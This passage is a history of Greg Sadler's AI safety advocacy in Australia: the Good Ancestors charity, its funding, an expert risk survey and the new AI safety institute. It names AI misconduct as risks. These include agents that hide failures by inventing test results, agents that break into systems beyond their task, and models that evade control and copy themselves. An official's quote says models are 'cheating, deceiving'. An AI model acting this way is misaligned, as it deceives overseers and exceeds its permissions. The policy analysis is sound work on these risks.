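In *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist on 8 April 2025, Sadler argued that Australia needed its own expertise. The United States was deregulating its technology industry and racing China, he wrote, so American companies were less likely to deal with dangers at the source. He also said Australia should meet its commitment under the Seoul Declaration, as every other country in the declaration had done. He thought relying on allies for technical knowledge was risky because they could use that dependence as leverage.

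Sadler still thought an AI Act had merit but expected it to face a "rocky political path". In March an American industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI, so a law might become part of a trade dispute. An institute could go ahead immediately without that risk. He suggested calling it a "security" institute, as Britain had just done with its own.

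It was sensible to ask first for the institute, which a government was more likely to grant than new legal powers. But the institute looks insufficient on the article's own premise. If American companies won't fix dangerous systems voluntarily, an Australian body can do little more than warn ministers about them unless parliament gives somebody the power to act.

### The election scorecard

On 24 March 2025, before the federal election in May, the campaign launched a new open letter calling for an institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. Signatories included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Paul Salmon, an Australian professor who studies human factors in safety. In the accompanying release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Sadler said failing to follow through on a formal commitment set "a dangerous precedent".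 The organisers compared AI to aviation, where strict safety rules had given people the confidence to fly.

They also launched an online scorecard for voters that rated parties and local candidates on whether they supported the institute and the Act. The organisers asked for positions, published the answers and added experts' evaluations. Parties that backed the policies got a green tick, and those without a clear position got an orange question mark.

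Australians for AI Safety published the results on 30 April in *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both policies had full support from the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots (a right-wing populist party), as well as from Pocock and other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes".

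Labor and the Coalition, one of which would lead the next government, both got question marks. The Coalition replied that Labor had "completely failed to take decisive action" and that holding roundtables and commissioning reports was not enough. It did not say whether it would create an institute or pass an Act. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, another advocacy group, called this "policrastination". The Coalition's reply was consistent with the dissenting report, in which its senators had also condemned the government's inaction but treated a new law as a last resort.

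A scorecard like this puts pressure on candidates who need votes from people who care about the issue. It worked best on small parties and independents, who had the most to gain from attention and would not have to pay for the policies. The campaigners had thought a hung parliament was quite possible, which would have given those candidates bargaining power, but Labor won a majority in the lower house.

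On 14 May the group sent its letter, which hundreds of people had signed by then, to the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025) states that "tens of thousands" of Australians had used the scorecard. No independent count has surfaced, and the group did not explain whether it meant separate people or website visits. Even the highest reading of that figure would be a small share of Australia's roughly 18 million voters, though a large audience for a subject that neither major party wanted to discuss.

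Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) records that Ayres later announced an institute, while the government's National AI Plan rejected a standalone AI Act.

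## Running Good Ancestors: money, colleagues and policy work, 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Good Ancestors had grown from one employee to a small team, funded at least partly by overseas grants.

### Money

The largest known award came from Open Philanthropy, the American funder that had also backed Chelsea Liang's biosecurity work and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy reports two grants totalling $582,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, an entry in an online database of grants, lists $580,236, dated December 2024. A later correction or a change in exchange rates could explain the difference. The grants were for advocacy on catastrophic risks in general, but the funder counts them as spending on the risks of advanced AI.

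ACX Grants made two grants but gave less in total. In 2024 it awarded $65,000 for Sadler's advocacy, the grant Ashby had recommended. Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler*, part of an index to the Astral Codex Ten blog, reproduces the announcement. The programme recorded a second grant, from its 2025 round, in a comment on Good Ancestors' fundraising page, but didn't give the amount. Longterm Wiki lists a separate $171,000 grant in 2024 but doesn't name the donor.

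Good Ancestors told potential donors in 2025 that it didn't want more than half its funding to come from a single source. Open Philanthropy's money comes to about $290,000 a year, so the charity would need at least that much from other sources. The 2024 ACX grant and the $171,000 total $236,000, which is more than $50,000 short even if both were for the same year. Good Ancestors had other income, including the second ACX grant, and may well have stayed within its limit, but the published figures aren't enough to check.

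Good Ancestors also used the rule in its fundraising, arguing that each small donation "unlocks" more money from larger funders. This is true only if a large funder wants to give more and the limit is what prevents it. The rule gives the charity some protection if one donor loses interest, but less if opinion shifts across the effective altruism movement, because Open Philanthropy and Astral Codex Ten both have ties to it.

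Britain's AI Security Institute paid for some of Good Ancestors' research on new AI risks. The charity recommends the institute as a model to the Australian government, and in an August 2025 submission it called the institute's work on AI and cyber security "world-leading". The funding is relevant when weighing these endorsements, though many people without British funding would agree with them.

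### Colleagues and boards

The new grants allowed Good Ancestors to hire Luke Freeman and Emily Grundy. Freeman had been chief executive of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and Grundy had researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nathan Sherburn, who had co-founded the operations arm of the Good Ancestors Project, was also on the team.

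Per Capita's *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026), a podcast page from January, introduces Sadler as chief executive. In February, Open Forum gave him the same title and described Grundy as a policy officer. The latest evidence of Freeman and Sherburn on the team is from 2025, and no newer staff list has turned up, so the team may have changed by December 2026.

Besides Effective Altruism Australia, Good Ancestors listed three organisations whose boards or advisory boards Sadler sat on. Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes, much as Good Ancestors does in Australia. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption ruined harvests. Ashgro handles money and administration for AI safety projects. The list doesn't separate full boards from advisory ones, so it doesn't show where Sadler had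 the legal duties of a charity director.

### Briefings and public pressure

Good Ancestors says it looks for a "policy window", a period when conditions make a change possible, and then for something useful it can add. It adapts overseas research to Australian conditions and takes the results to the government through an "inside game" of briefing politicians, their advisers and officials directly, and an "outside game" of working through the media and allied groups. By 2025 those groups included churches, unions, animal advocates and youth organisations.

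The reasoning is that a minister is less likely to forget a small charity's proposal if a union and a church have also raised it. Good Ancestors reports hearing such "echoes" when officials mention that they have come across similar ideas elsewhere.

The echoes might show that the method worked, or only that the ideas were already popular. Williams (2025), in *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, names the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering among the bodies that had called for a safety institute, and neither needed Good Ancestors' help to reach ministers.

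Good Ancestors also reports about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as in the previous year, but it doesn't give the earlier number, so readers can't tell how many meetings it held. It says that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions, but that it can't share all the evidence publicly. This is normal in lobbying, since offices don't want advisers to publicise confidential advice, but it means outsiders have to rely on the charity's word.

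The public half of the method is easier to see, especially in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, Good Ancestors responded by calling for measures that would give Australians reasons to trust AI (*New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*, Journal of Cyber Policy). On 19 August, during a government roundtable on economic reform, it released a survey of experts on AI risk. The trade publication InnovationAus covered the survey in *Gap analysis shows existing laws 'inadequate' for AI age*. Ten days after the release, Good Ancestors included the results in a submission to Home Affairs, Sadler's former department. In September, Sadler and a co-author wrote about them in The Strategist.

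### Asking 64 experts

Sadler was lead author of the survey, the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, and Freeman was a co-author. The 64 participants had expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Following the approach of Britain's national risk assessment, they rated how likely each of five threats was to cause harm in Australia and how severe the harm could be.

Two of the threats involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. One was an unreliable agent, which fails at its task and may hide the failure, for example by inventing the results of a security test. The other was an agent that competently does something without permission, such as breaking into a confidential database while doing market research.

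The third threat was the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The fourth was that AI would give more people dangerous capabilities, such as mounting a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. The last was loss of control, in which a developer can no longer contain a model, perhaps because it has copied itself elsewhere.

Good Ancestors' submission to Home Affairs, *Horizon 2* (2025), breaks down the answers. Each figure in the table is a share of the experts, not a probability.

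| Threat | Government measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Potential harm significant or worse | Potential harm catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
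| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55 per cent. Moderate harm began at about nine deaths or $20 million in damage, and significant harm at 41 deaths or $200 million. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or more than $20 billion.

The experts thought unreliable agents were the most likely to cause harm and loss of control would be the most destructive. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, which had a fair chance of happening and could kill many people. In The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), Sadler and the co-author put the chance of harm from such access at 40 to 50 per cent within five years. If it happened, they thought the likely toll would be 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. They put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10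 to 20 per cent.

The experts estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance of moderate or greater harm, not of hundreds of deaths a year. Such harm could include a single cyberattack on a large company that costs $20 million and kills nobody. The severity figure is a separate estimate, so multiplying it by the percentage would not give a sensible forecast.

The campaign's own press release encouraged the misreading. Australians for AI Safety wrote in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that 42 per cent of the experts expected dangerous capabilities to kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or do more than $20 billion in damage, unless the government regulated effectively. In the survey, those experts were judging the potential harm if the threat occurred, and only a third thought even moderate harm was likely.

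The results may also be better treated as informed opinion than as measurement. Good Ancestors was campaigning for an AI Act when it ran the survey, and experts who agree to answer questions about AI threats may worry about them more than those who decline. Contributors to the report included Alexander Saeri, who had helped with the 2023 workshops. Each of the 64 participants accounts for about 1.5 percentage points.

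In The Strategist, Sadler and his co-author compare loss of control with pandemics because they consider the two similar in likelihood and consequences. But forecasters can draw on past pandemics and have no comparable record of runaway AI. Sadler and his co-author also called 10 to 20 per cent "far from a remote chance", while British intelligence analysts' standard term for that range is "highly unlikely". Either description fits a risk of about one in seven, which is high for something that most of these experts thought could be catastrophic.

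### The case for waiting

The survey was a reply to the Productivity Commission, which had recommended that the government pause its mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The Commission wanted a "gap analysis" first, to establish which risks existing regulators could handle. Starting with that analysis is reasonable, because a new law that duplicates the rules for medical devices or aircraft would add costs without making anyone safer.

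Sadler agreed that the medicines regulator should deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but he argued that nobody was responsible for the general-purpose models those products are built on. This argument is stronger than the survey percentages, because a survey can show only that experts believe the law has a gap. Finding the gap requires comparing particular laws with particular cases.

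The Home Affairs submission does contain one such case, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent breaks into a computer system to achieve it. Computer crimes generally require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. The agent committed the act and the user never intended it, so a prosecutor might struggle to hold anybody responsible.

Sadler also objected to leaving the problem with Australian businesses, which can't repair a model that somebody else built. He compared this with telling Australians to install their own airbags and crumple zones. The comparison is a good argument for putting duties on developers, but it doesn't address how hard those duties are to enforce. Australia can stop an unsafe car at the border but can do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Good Ancestors itself cites research in which removing models' safeguards raised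 the share of dangerous requests they obeyed from under 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

The governing Labor Party had split over AI. Ayres preferred a "lighter touch", while Husic, his predecessor as industry minister, still wanted a comprehensive framework. Sadler's group said in the release that both were partly right, because existing regulators could manage some of the risks with enough money and coordination, but general-purpose models needed new rules.

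### An institute, but no AI Act

On 25 November 2025 the government announced that it would create an AI safety institute. Experts called it a "great start" in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), where Sadler described an institute as one of the key measures they had sought. The group presented the decision as a response to calls going back to 2023. Those calls did come before the decision, but the group's account leaves out the many others who wanted an institute.

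The institute would monitor AI risks, help ensure companies comply with Australian law and advise on where the law needed updating. Three months earlier, Good Ancestors had asked for something close to this, a technical body that was not itself a regulator. But the institute would be part of the industry department, and Ayres hoped AI would "revitalise industry". Sadler had told a Senate committee in 2024 that promoting AI competed with making it safe, and putting the institute in that department did little to separate the two jobs.

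Other supporters had practical concerns. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Williams that the institute would have to negotiate with companies for access to their models, so its leader needed to focus on the most advanced AI and have credibility in Silicon Valley. Saeri wanted money for computing as well as for staff. Good Ancestors then polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), they were excited about the institute but warned that too much red tape could deter the best candidates.

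The National AI Plan followed in December. It concentrated on AI's economic opportunities and avoided the mandatory rules the government had once proposed, as Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* noted. The government preferred to adapt existing laws as problems appeared, much as the Productivity Commission had advised. Sadler's side had secured the institute but, for the time being, not the AI Act.

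### A plan for an AI crisis

The plan also included promises to handle AI emergencies through the existing crisis framework and to examine how AI harms fitted into it. Sadler and Grundy addressed these promises in February 2026 in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*, the Strategist article that Open Forum republished. They wanted the framework to list AI incidents as a separate category, with a dedicated plan.

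Sadler and Grundy worried that officials would otherwise treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, the closest category available. They imagined a model that evades its operator's control and copies itself. The harm would come from the model's own behaviour, not from an intruder compromising a system, so the framework's definition of a cyber incident might not apply. Officials could then lose time deciding who was in charge, call in the wrong people and follow instructions for a different kind of emergency.

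The example of a model that copies itself is not clear-cut. The model has to run somewhere, and if it takes over other people's computers, it has compromised their integrity, so cyber responders would have a role. But they could clean up every affected machine and still need the developer's help to learn why the model had escaped and how to stop it doing so again. The other example is clearer, because a model can coach someone through making a biological weapon while every computer involved works normally.

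Sadler and Grundy wanted officials to meet AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before an emergency, through the government's existing networks with infrastructure companies. The plan would set out who could authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or asking a computing provider to help. It would also have to account for side effects, because switching off a model could disable an essential service that depends on it. The government would rehearse the plan in its national exercises and stay in contact with other countries, particularly the United States.

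Sadler and Grundy cited China as their precedent, calling it the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response. The listing means that somebody has had to think about the subject, but it doesn't prove that the government could respond well.

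The weak point is authority over foreign companies. An Australian official may know whom to call at an American developer but be unable to make it withdraw a model. Sadler and Grundy partly addressed this by proposing that the law on critical infrastructure clearly cover major AI computing providers. Sadler and his co-author had explained the previous September that the law covered AI infrastructure only when it served government or other critical infrastructure.

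That would give Australia more power over computing inside its borders, where it can at least regulate the owners of the machines. Sadler had argued in June 2025 for hosting more computing in Australia. He thought government investment in energy infrastructure and simpler regulation could make the country attractive for AI data centres.

### Towards compulsory rules

The institute was due in early 2026, but only in May did ABC News (2026) report the appointment of its first confirmed member, Kate Conroy. In July the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, gave the fullest public account of its work so far, calling it "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, quotes his warning that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". The 2025 survey had described much the same behaviour as unreliable and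 unauthorised agent actions.

The Albanese government was also becoming more willing to impose obligations. In *AI in Australia's interests*, released on 15 July 2026, it promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, including a legal duty on large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. Sadler, by contrast, had suggested public investment in energy to attract data centres.

On 20 August both houses of parliament agreed to set up a joint committee on AI. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From patchwork to playbook* that its recommendations could influence AI regulation across the economy for years. By 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had proposed AI safety mandates. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) carried academics' comments on whether the mandates went far enough to prevent harmful incidents. Less than a year after a national plan that avoided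 mandatory rules, the government was moving towards some of the mandatory rules Sadler had wanted. Charlton's speech suggests that one reason, unrelated to lobbying, was how AI models were behaving.
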